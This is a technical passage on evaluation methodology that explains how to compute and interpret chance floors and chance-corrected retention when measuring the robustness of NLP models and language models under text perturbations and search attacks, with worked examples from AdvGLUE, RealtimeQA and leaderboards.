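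Poliak and colleagues tested a neural classifier on ten inference datasets without showing it the premises. It clearly beat the majority floor on six, with 69.0% on SNLI, and gave every pair the most common label on the other four. On one dataset, which researchers had generated from templates, it scored 86.6%, while the best published system had scored 80.6% with the premises. Some of this performance may be legitimate, since a hypothesis such as "The judge was aware of the dismissing" is plausible by itself. Poliak and colleagues accept that world knowledge can be part of understanding language, but they object to scores that come from statistical accidents in the data.

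Even when labels are balanced, a classifier can beat chance without seeing the premise. *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (2021) reports that always giving one label scores 33.3% on a balanced set of clinical sentence pairs, while a hypothesis-only classifier scores 62.6%. Machine-written hypotheses also contain clues to the label. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports high hypothesis-only accuracy on data written by language models, and classifiers trained on one model's data also worked well on data from other models. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still uses a hypothesis-only baseline, trained with ELECTRA, a pre-trained language model.

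These floors matter most when an attack alters only part of the input. If a tester scrambles every SNLI premise beyond recognition but leaves the hypotheses alone, a system could still score 69% from the hypotheses. The best published system in 2018 had a clean score of 89.3%, so at 69% its retention ratio would be 0.77, even if it could no longer use the premises. The 69% floor is not suitable for attacks on the hypotheses, because they damage the clues that make that score possible.

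A hypothesis-only score also depends on the classifier. The simple one scored 67.0% on SNLI and the neural one 69.0%, and a stronger one might find more clues. The score is therefore a lower bound on how well the labels can be predicted from the hypotheses alone. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing the examples the classifier solved doesn't fix the data. If a researcher deletes all contradictions containing "no", the word becomes a sign of the other two labels.

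A tester can also measure a baseline on the system itself by removing the evidence and keeping the original labels. One way is to pair each hypothesis with another example's premise. A system that compares the two sentences will respond to the new pair, so its answers should match the original labels only about a third of the time on balanced three-label data. If it scores much higher, it is probably relying on the hypothesis alone. Blanking the premise or replacing it with other text works similarly, although unfamiliar input may change a system's answers for reasons unrelated to the missing evidence.

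### Nonsense questions with findable answers

Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, built NonsenseQA, a test whose questions contain no evidence about which answer is correct. Each of the 1,000 questions is a string of five to twenty random words with four options, also made of random words. A program picks the correct option at random. Thirteen open language models answered the questions with a letter from A to D, after seeing five solved examples of the same kind.

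Random guessing scores 25%. The researchers also put the correct option in the same position in every example and test question, and repeated this for each position. Two models, GPT-OSS-20B and Nemotron-Cascade-8B, then averaged above 95%, and the lowest average of any model was 40.3%. Some models mentioned the examples in their reasoning, while others seemed to follow the pattern without mentioning it.

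(The paper is inconsistent about the original, unmoved order. An appendix gives about 25% for every model, but the table of detailed results gives between 34.4% and 99.4%. The averages in that table fit four runs per model, although the design calls for five, so the column for the original order probably holds one of the moved runs.)

The majority floor explains these results. When every correct answer is in the same position, a predictor that always chooses that position scores 100%, although the uniform floor is still 25%. The models learned the position from the solved examples in the prompt, so they were using part of their input but not the question.

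The same effect can make an attack look beneficial. On CommonsenseQA, a real five-option test, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano scored 63.9% with the original order and up to 94.4%, a PDR of −48%, when researchers moved the correct answers in the examples and questions together. To avoid this, a tester can shuffle the options independently in the examples and the test questions.

Nowak and colleagues instead replaced the letters with identical dashes and had the models write out the chosen option in full. A program then picked the option closest in meaning to the reply. Average scores on NonsenseQA fell to between 26.8% and 54.0%, so some models still found part of the pattern.

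### Why a language model can score below 1/k

A uniform guesser always gives a permitted answer, but a language model may not, and some scoring programs count an unreadable reply as an error. If a share v of the model's replies is readable, and those are random guesses, its expected accuracy on a task with k labels is v/k. With two labels and 80% readable replies, that is 40%, ten points below the 50% expected from uniform guessing.

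Other programs replace each unreadable reply with a random option, which Nowak and colleagues describe as standard for multiple-choice tests. This adds (1 − v)/k to a guessing model's expected accuracy, bringing it back to 1/k. A model that never gives a readable answer thus scores 0% on a two-label task with one program and 50% with another. Results from the two programs are not comparable unless the testers also report v.

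The reading rule can affect scores even when the questions contain no damaged text. On MMLU-Pro, Nowak and colleagues looked first for the phrase "answer is", which worked for more than 90% of replies from eleven of their thirteen models. For one DeepSeek model, it worked for only 73%, mainly because of formatting faults such as missing spaces. They recovered the remaining answers with looser rules, but a program without those rules would have counted over a quarter of that model's replies as errors.

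### Which floor to report

The floor should be calculated on the same texts as the attacked score, with the same measure and the same treatment of unreadable replies. Which floor to use depends on the claim. To show that a system still uses the text, a tester needs the score of the best predictor that ignores it. For accuracy, this is the majority floor, the score from always choosing the most common label. If the attack alters only part of the input, the tester also needs to measure how well a predictor scores using only the unaltered part. The uniform floor, the expected score from choosing among the permitted labels with equal probability, better describes guessing by a language model that has seen the labels but has no information about their frequencies.

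A system can score below the majority floor without guessing. Suppose a system correctly labels 80% of the duplicate pairs in QQP and 50% of the other pairs. Its accuracy is 61%, just below the majority floor of 63.2%, but a guesser that answered "duplicate" equally often would average only 47%. The system is using the text, but it answers "duplicate" too often to achieve high accuracy.

Testers should report both the uniform and the majority floor. The two are the same on balanced data, so reporting both takes no extra work there. On MRPC, an attacked score of 65% is 15 points above the uniform floor but about 3 below the majority floor, so a reader who sees only one of them could easily misjudge what the attack left intact.

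## Rescaling between the floor and the clean score

Chance-corrected retention builds the comparison with a floor into the score itself. The tester subtracts the floor c from both the attacked score a and the clean score s0, then divides:

(a − c)/(s0 − c).

The result is 1 if the attack does no damage and 0 if it brings the system down to the floor.

### Knowing and guessing

The formula follows from a simple model of how a system answers. Suppose it knows the answers to a share K of the questions and guesses the rest, and each guess is right with probability c. Its score is

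s = K + (1 − K)c,

and solving for K gives

K = (s − c)/(1 − c).

K is (s0 − c)/(1 − c) on clean text and (a − c)/(1 − c) under attack. Dividing the second by the first cancels 1 − c and leaves chance-corrected retention, (a − c)/(s0 − c). If the model holds, this is the number of items the system answers without guessing under attack, as a share of the number it answers without guessing on clean text.

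The earlier fall from 90% to 60% gives a plain ratio of 0.67. On a balanced two-label task, K falls from 80% to 20%, so the corrected value is only 0.25. For a part-of-speech tagger with a floor of 16%, the corrected value is 0.59.

The share lost after correction is

(s0 − a)/(s0 − c) = PDR × s0/(s0 − c).

The correction multiplies the performance drop rate by s0/(s0 − c), which is 2.25 for the two-label classifier and 1.22 for the tagger. The multiplier grows without limit as the clean score approaches the floor, so corrected values for weak systems are unstable.

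GPT-4's 2023 results on AdvGLUE show how correcting for chance affects real scores. The plain ratios for sentiment and MNLI are similar, at 0.80 and 0.84. With uniform-guessing floors of 50% and 33.3%, the corrected values are 0.53 and 0.74. By this measure, GPT-4 lost nearly twice as large a share of its above-chance accuracy on sentiment as on MNLI.

Examiners have long used the same correction for multiple-choice tests. A right answer earns one point and a wrong answer on a question with k options costs 1/(k − 1) points, so a blind guess earns nothing on average. A candidate who answers a share s of the questions correctly averages

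s − (1 − s)/(k − 1) = (s − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k)

points per question, which is K with the uniform floor. *STEER-ME* (2025), a test of microeconomic reasoning in language models, scores answers this way and cites a 1993 paper by Budescu and Bar-Hillel for the method.

Some tests mix questions with different numbers of options. *MuseBench* (2026), which tests how well AI models understand audiovisual art, corrects each single-answer question using its own floor and then averages the results. Correcting the overall score with an average floor can give a different result. Suppose half of a test has two options per question and half has five, and a system knows every answer in the two-option half but guesses in the other, scoring 60% overall. Correcting each question separately gives 0.50, the share of answers it knows. Using the average floor of 35% gives 25/65, or 0.38, because this method gives more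 weight to questions with more options.

K also has the form of Cohen's kappa, but with a fixed chance term. *Evaluating the Apperception Engine* (2020), which assesses a system that predicts hidden sensor values, calculates kappa as (a − r)/(1 − r), where a is accuracy and r is the chance of a random match. In one domain the system has to predict all 11 two-valued cells correctly, so r is 1 in 2,048 and kappa is almost the same as accuracy. The chance term of the usual kappa may change under attack, in which case 1 − c no longer cancels.

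### The Zéroe scores after correction

Under Eger and Benz's lookalike-character attack at p = 0.8, toxic comment detection had the highest plain ratio, although the detector did no better than guessing. The table corrects RoBERTa's old scores using the floors from Eger and Benz's charts. Each cell gives the plain ratio, then the corrected value. For toxic comments, both come from AUROC, with a floor of 0.5.

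| Task | Floor | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | 16% | 0.83 → 0.80 | 0.50 → 0.40 | 0.23 → 0.08 |
| Inference | 33.3% | 0.59 → 0.35 | 0.39 → 0.03 | 0.38 → 0.02 |
| Toxic comments | 0.5 | 0.92 → 0.84 | 0.69 → 0.33 | 0.52 → −0.05 |

At p = 0.8, the tagging calculation is (22.44 − 16)/(96.65 − 16), or 6.44/80.65. The order of the three tasks reverses, with tagging now highest and toxic comments lowest. But all three values are very close to zero, so the ranking matters less than the conclusion that the attack removed nearly all of RoBERTa's ability on every task.

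The columns for milder attacks are more informative. At p = 0.2 the correction leaves the order unchanged, but it shows that inference had already lost about two-thirds of its above-floor score. At p = 0.5 the other two tasks kept at least 0.33, but inference was almost at its floor, which is why its plain ratio hardly changes between p = 0.5 and p = 0.8.

Toxic comment detection does not always score lowest after correction. Inserting symbols at p = 0.8 reduced its AUROC to 0.66, which gives a corrected value of 0.37, compared with 0.03 for tagging and 0.02 for inference. The reversal under lookalikes therefore reflects that attack's effect on the detector rather than an automatic result of the formula.

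The tagging result depends on the floor. Using the uniform floor of 5.9% instead of 16% raises the corrected value from 0.08 to 0.18 under lookalikes at p = 0.8, and from 0.03 to 0.14 under inserted symbols.

Eger and Benz remark that performance under the heaviest lookalike attack falls below their chance baseline. The remark directly follows a sentence about inference, but in their table of undefended scores only toxic comment detection is below its baseline. Inference accuracy was 34.37%, a point above uniform guessing and level with the 34.3% obtained by always predicting the most common label on SNLI, the dataset they used.

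Some of their defended taggers did fall below 16%. A model trained on fully shuffled words tagged only 10.46% of words correctly when tested on heavily inserted symbols, compared with 18.15% for the undefended model. Rescaled between the floor and the model's own clean score, that result is −0.07 with the majority floor and 0.05 with the uniform floor, because the model did worse than always giving the most common tag but better than choosing among the 17 tags at random.

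### Scrambled text and a measured floor

In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) applied the same formula to language models and measured the floor separately for each model. They took 346 multiple-choice questions about recent news from the RealtimeQA dataset, each with a passage containing the answer. They scrambled the letters inside the words of the passage but left the question and options readable. In the hardest setting, which scrambles every word completely, "Jon Rahm won" became "oJn amRh wno".

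To measure the floor, they replaced the letters with random ones instead of reordering them. A model then had to answer from the question, the options, its general knowledge and the few parts of the passage that survived, such as numerals. They named the corrected score Relative Performance Gain (RPG):

RPG = (scrambled accuracy − substituted accuracy)/(original accuracy − substituted accuracy).

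The table gives results for the hardest setting. All the models are now outdated. The last column replaces the measured floor with 25%, the expected score from guessing uniformly among four options.

| Model | Clean | Scrambled | Measured floor | Plain ratio | RPG | Corrected, 25% floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97.69% | 93.35% | 62.14% | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| GPT-3.5 | 97.11% | 81.79% | 52.60% | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
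| text-davinci-003 | 93.93% | 77.46% | 54.91% | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Llama-2-70b | 88.44% | 67.92% | 57.23% | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Falcon-180b | 84.68% | 65.03% | 57.23% | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.67 |

Every measured floor is more than twice the uniform floor of 25%, so the models could often choose the right option without a readable passage. The choice of floor matters for the weaker models. Llama-2-70b appears to keep two-thirds of its ability with the uniform floor, but only a third with its measured floor. Cao and colleagues wanted to know whether models can read scrambled text, so the measured floor fits their question better.

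The paper describes GPT-4 as keeping 87.8% of its original performance, which is easy to misread. The figure is the share of GPT-4's gain from the readable passage that remained after the passage was scrambled. GPT-4 kept 96% of its original accuracy.

Llama-2-70b and Falcon-180b have the same measured floor and the same plain ratio to three decimal places (0.768), but their RPGs are 0.34 and 0.28 respectively. For a plain ratio r, clean score s0 and floor c, the corrected value is (r·s0 − c)/(s0 − c), which rises with s0 whenever r is below 1 and c is above zero. Llama had the higher clean score, so it was still further above the floor after the same proportional loss.

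A model's measured floor can also fall below chance, as it did on DREAM, a set of three-option questions about dialogues. GPT-3.5 scored 26.07% when random letters replaced the dialogue, below the 33.3% expected from guessing. Its accuracy fell from 92.48% on clean dialogues to 45.61% on fully scrambled ones, while text-davinci-003 fell from 92.29% to 52.44%. Using each model's measured floor, the RPG is 0.29 for GPT-3.5 and 0.18 for text-davinci-003, whose floor was 43.85%. With a shared floor of 33.3%, the values are 0.21 and 0.32, so the ranking reverses.

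GPT-3.5's floor may be low because the model often declined to choose an option when it could not read the dialogue, and the scoring counted each refusal as an error. If so, the low floor would make every answer it attempted on scrambled text look like understanding. The uniform floor avoids this, but it ignores what text-davinci-003 could guess from the question. Publishing the measured floor beside the accuracies lets readers calculate the rescaled score both ways.

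Cao and colleagues reported only accuracy for AQuA-RAT, a set of mathematics questions with five options. When they fully scrambled the questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 52.76% to 29.92% and text-davinci-003's from 46.85% to 26.77%. The ratio of scrambled to clean accuracy is 0.57 for both models. Subtracting a uniform floor of 20% from each accuracy before dividing lowers the ratios to 0.30 and 0.25.

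The percentages are consistent with a test of 254 questions, with the two models answering 76 and 68 correctly when the questions were scrambled. *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (2024) suggests comparing a score with the full range of scores from random guessing, as well as the average. A guesser would get about 51 right on average and 68 or more less than 1% of the time, so both models probably did better than guessing.

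The difference between the two models is much less certain. Cao and colleagues included four solved examples in the prompt and repeated the test with different amounts of scrambling in those examples. The table gives the corrected values for fully scrambled questions, calculated from the original 20% floor and clean scores.

| Words scrambled in the solved examples | None | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
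| GPT-3.5 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

Neither row follows a steady trend, and the ranking reverses in the 50% column. The gap between 0.30 and 0.25 could easily be noise.

### How leaderboards subtract chance

General leaderboards also subtract chance, but they usually put the top of the scale at a perfect score, where chance-corrected retention has the clean score. According to *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, uses

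(raw − low)/(high − low).

If low is the guessing score and high is 1, this is K. The 2025 paper notes that a suitable high score can be hard to determine. For its own analysis, it sets low and high to the lowest and highest scores in bootstrap samples, which researchers create by repeatedly resampling the results. A zero on that scale means that the model matched the lowest score in the samples, not that it was guessing.

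Subtracting chance without dividing leaves the tasks on different scales. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the report on the Gopher model, subtracts the guessing score from accuracy on each multiple-choice question in 62 BIG-bench tasks. This didn't change the broad pattern of results. But a perfect model would score 50 points on two-option questions and 80 on five-option ones, so readers can't tell from the adjusted scores which task is closer to a perfect score.

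Hugging Face used the full correction on its second Open LLM Leaderboard. The first version showed raw scores, as its maintainers explained to a user in *are benchmark scores normalised to a baseline?*. Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* describes the later method. On GPQA, a test with four options per question, a raw score of 60% becomes (60 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 46.67 out of 100. For free-answer tests such as MATH, the floor is zero, so the scores stay the same.

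If a benchmark contains several tasks, the method corrects each task's score before averaging. In the documentation's example, three reasoning tasks with two, five and three answer options have raw scores of 70%, 40% and 60%, which become 40, 25 and 40. Their average falls from 56.7 to 35.

Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* points out that the correction also changes how much each benchmark affects a model's overall rank. A gain of 10 raw points becomes 20 corrected points on a two-option test, 13.3 on GPQA and 10 on MATH.

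Dividing the chance-corrected attacked score by the chance-corrected clean score gives chance-corrected retention. If an attack lowered a model's GPQA accuracy from 60% to 42.5%, its corrected score would fall from 46.67 to 23.33, a retention of 0.50, while the ratio of the uncorrected scores would be 0.71. A leaderboard that already corrects for chance could use the same formula in a robustness test.

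Several recent robustness papers nevertheless do not adjust their scores for chance. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026) reports the F1 score on altered text, the absolute drop and the attack success rate. *CHAOS* (2025), which tests how well models read damaged charts, combines absolute and relative drops in performance into one score. A model whose performance does not degrade gets the maximum of 1.0, so a model that guesses could get a perfect score, as it could with the plain ratio. This is a smaller problem for questions with free-form answers.

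*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) compares models with a random baseline but does not rescale the scores. On average, the models' robustness was 43.4% higher than the baseline on IMDB, a set of film reviews, and 62.9% higher on BoolQ. The paper leaves the ToRR benchmark out of the comparison because ToRR does not provide a baseline for each of its datasets. *BetterBench* (2024), a checklist for assessing benchmarks, gives full marks for reporting random performance only to benchmarks that state the random score for every task. Without that score, later researchers have to reconstruct the floor before they can correct for chance.

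### Systems that neither know nor guess

Real systems can have partial knowledge of an answer, rather than either knowing it or guessing at random. If an attack leaves a system able to rule out two of the four options on every question, and it guesses between the other two, it scores 50%. With a perfect clean score, its corrected retention is 0.33. Under the formula's assumptions, this would mean that the system knows a third of the answers, when it actually has partial knowledge of all of them and is certain of none. The value is still correct as the share of the above-floor score that survived.

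Attacks can also change which answers a system gives most often. Suppose a classifier scores 90% on MRPC, where 68.4% of the pairs in the development set are positive. If an attack makes it label every pair "positive", it scores 68.4%, and its corrected retention with the uniform floor is 0.46. If the attack makes it label every pair "negative", it scores 31.6%, and its corrected retention is −0.46. The classifier is equally useless in both cases because it has stopped using the text.

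*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025), a study of how models recognise emotion in speech, accounts for such preferences with a third baseline beside the uniform and majority ones: the expected accuracy of random guesses that use each label as often as the model did. On MRPC, a classifier that always predicts "positive" has a floor of 68.4% and one that always predicts "negative" has a floor of 31.6%, and each classifier's accuracy equals its floor.

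To use such a floor in a robustness test, the tester needs to calculate it twice, as c0 from the clean answers and cₐ from the attacked ones. Corrected retention is then the ratio of two ordinary kappas:

[(a − cₐ)/(1 − cₐ)] ÷ [(s0 − c0)/(1 − c0)].

Rescaling with kappa separates a change in answer preferences from a loss of information, but it requires counts of the system's answers, which many papers don't publish. It can also hide practical damage, since a spam filter that starts labelling everything "spam" harms its users even if its kappa is no worse than a guessing filter's. The fixed floor is better for measuring lost accuracy, and kappa is better for measuring how far the answers still depend on the text.

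Errors that a search attack causes systematically are harder to fit into the model, because they are not random guesses. Let M be the share of questions on which the attack has misled the system into a certain error. The system knows a share K and guesses the remainder, so its score is

s = K + (1 − K − M)c,

and the correction gives

(s − c)/(1 − c) = K − Mc/(1 − c).

On a two-label task, the corrected value is K − M. Suppose an attacked system reliably answers 40% of the items correctly, is misled into wrong answers on another 40% and picks at random on the remaining 20%. Its score is 50% and its corrected value is zero, despite the items it still answers reliably. With four options, the same shares give a score of 45% and a corrected value of 0.27. The corrected values differ only because a random pick is less likely to be correct when there are more options, so each misled answer lowers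 the score less relative to guessing.

Chance-corrected retention is therefore easier to interpret for fixed-rate perturbations, which don't select texts according to the system's answers. When explaining why it rescales scores, Hugging Face likewise treats the random score as the lowest reasonable result only if the benchmark is not adversarial. For a search attack, the attacked accuracy and attack success rate should appear beside any corrected value, because a value near zero could come from a system that guesses or from one that knows some answers and gets others wrong.

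### Whether to clip negative values

Negative corrected scores make no sense as a share of surviving knowledge, so some testers replace them with zero, as Hugging Face did on its leaderboard. In a user's copy of the leaderboard's results, hosted on Hugging Face, the lowest raw GPQA score is 21%, which would correct to about −5, but the lowest corrected score listed is 0. Cao and colleagues print negative values only as "< 0".

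Clipping prevents a single very low result from dominating an average. The lowest possible value of chance-corrected retention is −c/(s0 − c), which a system reaches when the attack makes every answer wrong. With a clean score of 90%, that is −1.25 on a two-label task but only −0.125 on a test with ten options. Without clipping, total failure would lower an average ten times as much on the two-label task, even though it is the worst possible result on both.

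But clipping negative corrected scores to zero also rewards lucky guesses. A system that guesses on 100 two-option questions will usually score a few points above or below 50%. Its corrected score averages zero if the tester keeps negative values, but about 4 points out of 100 if the tester clips them, because unlucky results no longer offset lucky ones. *MuseBench* keeps negative values, so uniform guessing has an expected score of zero there.

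Readers can't tell bad luck from systematic failure when a report gives only a label such as "< 0". In the RealtimeQA test with complete scrambling, Llama-2-7b scored 38.73%, two questions below the measured floor of 39.31%. Its clean score of 47.40% was only 28 questions above the floor, so its RPG was −2/28, or −0.07. That small negative value is consistent with guessing, but a score of 20% on a balanced two-label task with many questions is not, because a system must use the text to be wrong that often.

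Testers should therefore publish the unclipped value with the raw scores, and say so if they clip before averaging. They should not calculate retention when the clean score is at or below the floor. With a floor of 50%, a fall from 48% to 45% gives a retention of −5 divided by −2, or 2.5. This would rank a classifier that was already worse than chance above working ones.

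## Guessing baselines when the worst result is selected

In chance-corrected retention, the floor c is the expected accuracy of a guesser that answers each text once. A search attack collects many answers per text and keeps a wrong one if it finds any, so it can push a guesser's accuracy far below c.

### Ten chances to be wrong

Suppose a guesser answers afresh each time and is right with probability c. If an attack tries m altered versions of a text, the guesser survives only by getting all m right, which has probability

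c^m.

With c = 0.5, a guesser has about a 0.1% chance of being right on all ten tries, so its attack success rate (ASR) is about 99.9% even though it has no skill for the attack to reduce.

A predictor that always gives the majority label has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero, however many versions of the text the attack tries. On a balanced two-label task, its accuracy stays at 50%. A predictor that guesses at random for each version also starts at 50% and ignores the text, but its accuracy falls almost to zero under attack. Ordinary chance accuracy therefore can't serve as a lower bound on accuracy under a search attack.

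A language model can also guess without any randomness. Testers often set it to give the same answer to the same text, but if it can't identify the right answer, its reply may still depend on accidental details of the wording. Each alteration then produces a new guess, so the model is as easy to break as one that flips a coin.

For a system that knows a share K of the answers and guesses the rest afresh, the score after m tries is K + (1 − K)c^m. With K = 80% and c = 0.5, the clean score is 90% and ten tries reduce it to 80%. Chance-corrected retention is then 0.30/0.40, or 0.75, although the system still knows everything it knew before. Using c^m as the floor for the attacked score fixes this:

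[(a − c^m)/(1 − c^m)] ÷ [(s0 − c)/(1 − c)] = 0.80/0.80 = 1.

The correction requires knowing the number of tries and assumes that guesses are independent, so it is probably more useful as a check than as a standard score.

A good system can look fragile if its answers vary from run to run. If a system has a 90% chance of answering correctly on every try, whatever the alteration, it answers all ten tries correctly only 35% of the time. To detect this, the tester can save the text on which the search stopped and run the system on it once more. This system's score will return to 90%, and the score of a system that guesses afresh each time will return to c. A score that stays low shows that the failures are repeatable. But a system that always gives the same answer to the same text will also repeat an unlucky guess, so the retest can't rule out guessing as the cause of its failures.

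### The lowest score among many prompts

When testers attack a shared prompt, they usually report the lowest dataset accuracy among m prompts. Lucky and unlucky guesses largely cancel out over a dataset, so this lowers a guesser's accuracy much less than picking the worst change for each sentence does.

Let F(k) be the probability that a guesser gets at most k of n examples right. The lowest of m independent results is at least k right answers with probability [1 − F(k − 1)]^m. Summing over k gives the expected minimum accuracy:

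(1/n) Σₖ₌₁ⁿ [1 − F(k − 1)]^m.

| Examples in the dataset | c = 0.5, 10 prompts | c = 0.5, 100 prompts | c = 1/3, 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | practically 0% | practically 0% |
| 200 | 45% | 41% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 46% | 30% |

With one example, the formula reduces to c^m, the chance of surviving a search on a single sentence.

Suppose the worst of 100 prompts scores 42% on 200 two-label examples. Guessing could easily produce this result, since the lowest of 100 random guessers would score 42% or below about 76% of the time. Comparing the score with a single guesser would make the prompt look actively misleading, because one guesser would do that badly only about 1.4% of the time.

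Selecting the worst result also lowers competent models' scores. If a model is right 80% of the time under every prompt and its errors are independent across prompts, the worst of 100 prompts will score about 73% on 200 examples. Real errors overlap because a model gets some questions wrong under every wording, so the actual drop is smaller. Testing the worst prompt on new examples removes this effect.

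Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, reworded individual queries without changing their meaning and used the worst performance as a lower bound. For Llama-2-70B-chat, now an old model, the worst performance was 9.38%, and the gap between worst and best was 45.48%. Some gap would appear even if wording made no difference, because the best and worst of several noisy results usually differ. The team also found it hard to identify the worst wording in advance. This would happen if the differences were due to chance, but also if the models were sensitive to wording in ways nobody yet understands.

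### The best of many prompts

In *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, Yauney and Mimno worked out the mirror image of this problem. Developers often try many prompts on a small validation set (examples reserved for making such choices) and report the best score. The usual comparison is with the average score of one guesser. Yauney and Mimno compare it instead with the best of t independent guessers, whose expected accuracy is

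(1/n) Σₖ₌₀ⁿ k[F(k)^t − F(k − 1)^t].

With one prompt, the expected best accuracy equals c. With ten prompts and 100 two-label examples, it is 0.575. Reaching that level with 1,000 examples takes more than 10,000 prompts. Because a fair coin is symmetrical, the expected worst accuracy for ten prompts on those 100 examples is 0.425, as far below 0.5 as the best is above it. For other values of c, a tester can find the expected worst accuracy by applying the formula to errors, which have probability 1 − c, and subtracting the result from 1.

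Yauney and Mimno tested six language models on 16 tasks, choosing the best of up to 200 sets of solved examples to put in the prompt. They chose small, compressed models, all now outdated. Of 288 experiments, 255 beat the average guesser, but only 199 beat the expected best guesser. The other 56, or 22% of the apparent successes, did no better than the best of many guessers would be expected to do. They also re-examined another group's published study, which had tried 320 prompt formats on tasks with 1,000 examples each. The problem was milder there, with 5 of the 51 above-chance results falling below the stricter baseline.

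They also checked whether beating the stricter baseline predicts above-chance performance on new data. They chose a prompt on three-quarters of each dataset and tested it on the rest. Comparing the validation score with the ordinary baseline, c, correctly predicted whether the test score would be above chance 82% of the time, compared with 79% for the stricter baseline. But most test scores were above chance anyway, and many prompts that beat the ordinary baseline in validation failed to beat chance on the test data. The AUROC, which is less affected by that imbalance, was 0.67 for the ordinary baseline and 0.80 for the stricter one. The stricter baseline is the better choice for a tester who wants to avoid false claims of skill.

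The calculation requires the number of prompts tried, which papers often omit. In a random sample of 20 papers from a 2023 conference that studied prompting with examples, Yauney and Mimno found three that explicitly reported the best score over several prompts. Only one of these gave the number of tries. A worst-case robustness score is equally hard to interpret without the number of tries.

### Test sets made from other models' mistakes

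Selection can also happen before the test begins. If a benchmark builder keeps only texts that fooled certain models, an independent guesser still has an expected score of c, because its answers are unrelated to the builder's choice. The fooled models score zero on those texts if they give the same answers again.

Other models fall in between. Suppose a new model repeats the old models' wrong answer on 60% of the stored texts and classifies the other 40% with 90% accuracy. It scores 0.4 × 90%, or 36%, which is below chance on a two-label task even though the model may be very good on ordinary text.

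AdvGLUE shows this effect, although only some of its examples had to fool every stand-in model. Wang, Xu and colleagues applied that rule to word-level and syntactic attacks, which supply 3,218 of the 4,978 test examples. They did not apply it to the other 1,760, which contain distracting additions or come from human-written examples and templates. They then tested new copies of BERT and RoBERTa, trained from different random starting points. BERT scored below random guessing on every task, including two-label sentiment, where it scored 33.03%.

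The filter is only part of the explanation. BERT averaged between 32% and 46% on the five types of word-level attack, but only 24% on the distracting additions and 11% to 23% on the four human-written sets. One of these sets has 57 reading questions, all labelled "not answered", and BERT got six right. Uniform guessing would get about half right on average, and always answering "not answered" would get them all right. Another set consists of examples that people wrote specifically to fool language models.

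ELECTRA, which was not one of the stand-in models, scored 23.03% on the two-label task RTE. That is 70 right answers out of 304, far fewer than random guessing would plausibly get. Wang, Xu and colleagues take ELECTRA's low overall score as evidence that different models share weaknesses. This seems reasonable, but we can't tell from the scores whether the models share a weakness to altered words or to distracting additions.

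Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied selecting examples without altering their text. They used AFLite, which filters easy examples out of a dataset. A chosen model, the adversary, first converts each example into a list of numbers. AFLite then trains many simple classifiers on these numbers, removes the test examples that most of them get right, and repeats this on the rest.

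Phang and colleagues tested 18 models on MNLI, and most scored between 80% and 90% on the full test data. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45% (chance is about 33%). Filtering lowered a model's score most when the model and the adversary came from the same pre-trained model. The weakest models sometimes scored below chance after filtering with weak adversaries. Phang and colleagues suggest that such filters keep examples that break the simple rules of thumb that weak models rely on.

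The filter also kept a disproportionate number of examples on which human annotators disagreed. Even a perfect reader loses points when labels are wrong, and selection increases the loss. If 10% of the labels in a two-label dataset are wrong and a builder keeps only the examples that a perfect reader "failed", the reader's score falls from 90% to 0%. Real filters are less extreme, but part of the drop on a filtered set can come from disputed labels.

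The same selection affects tests of knowledge. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents 2,500 difficult academic questions, chosen after rejecting any that leading language models answered correctly before submission. The paper treats the low scores of leading models at the time as a sign of a large gap between models and experts. For the models used to screen the questions, the selection itself produced some of that gap. Those models could still score above zero, because a model that guessed wrong on a multiple-choice question during screening could guess right the next time.

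### What a score below chance shows

A score well below chance rules out independent guessing if the dataset is large enough and unreadable replies didn't cause the low score. With two labels, it also means that the answers carry information about the labels. Reversing each of ELECTRA's answers on the adversarial RTE pairs would give 77%. Reversal helps less with three labels, because rejecting an answer that is probably wrong still leaves two others. ELECTRA scored 14.62% on one part of the adversarial MNLI data, and choosing randomly between the two labels it didn't give would average about 43%.

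A model can score below chance on these texts and still do better than guessing at the task itself. ELECTRA had the highest average clean score of the ten systems that Wang, Xu and colleagues tested, and reversing its answers on ordinary text would make it much less accurate. Its low score came from texts that the benchmark's builders selected or wrote to mislead models.

A score below chance does not prove that a system understands the text and then goes wrong. A system that always gives one label scores below 50% when that label is the less common one. A system that guesses at random, but always repeats its guess for the same text, scores 0% on texts that a search selected because the system got them wrong. Its answers depend on the text, but not on what the text means. A second such system with a different random seed would score about 50% on those texts, so testing a separately trained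 copy of a system can help to distinguish errors specific to one copy from weaknesses that both share.

### A guesser with a 50% attack success rate

In *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023) reported results for random guessing alongside those for ten models, all now outdated. They ran the models on stored texts from five AdvGLUE tasks and from ANLI, a language inference dataset that people wrote to fool models. The row labelled "Random" gives an attack success rate (ASR) of 50.0% for the two-label tasks and 66.7% for the three-label ones.

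The two-label figure matches that of the earlier coin-flipping model. That model has an ASR of 50% but a retention ratio of 1, because chance turns as many wrong answers right as right answers wrong. With three labels, two-thirds of the guesser's right answers become wrong, so 2/9 of all the texts change from right to wrong and another 2/9 change from wrong to right.

These values apply only to stored texts, not to a search against the guesser itself.

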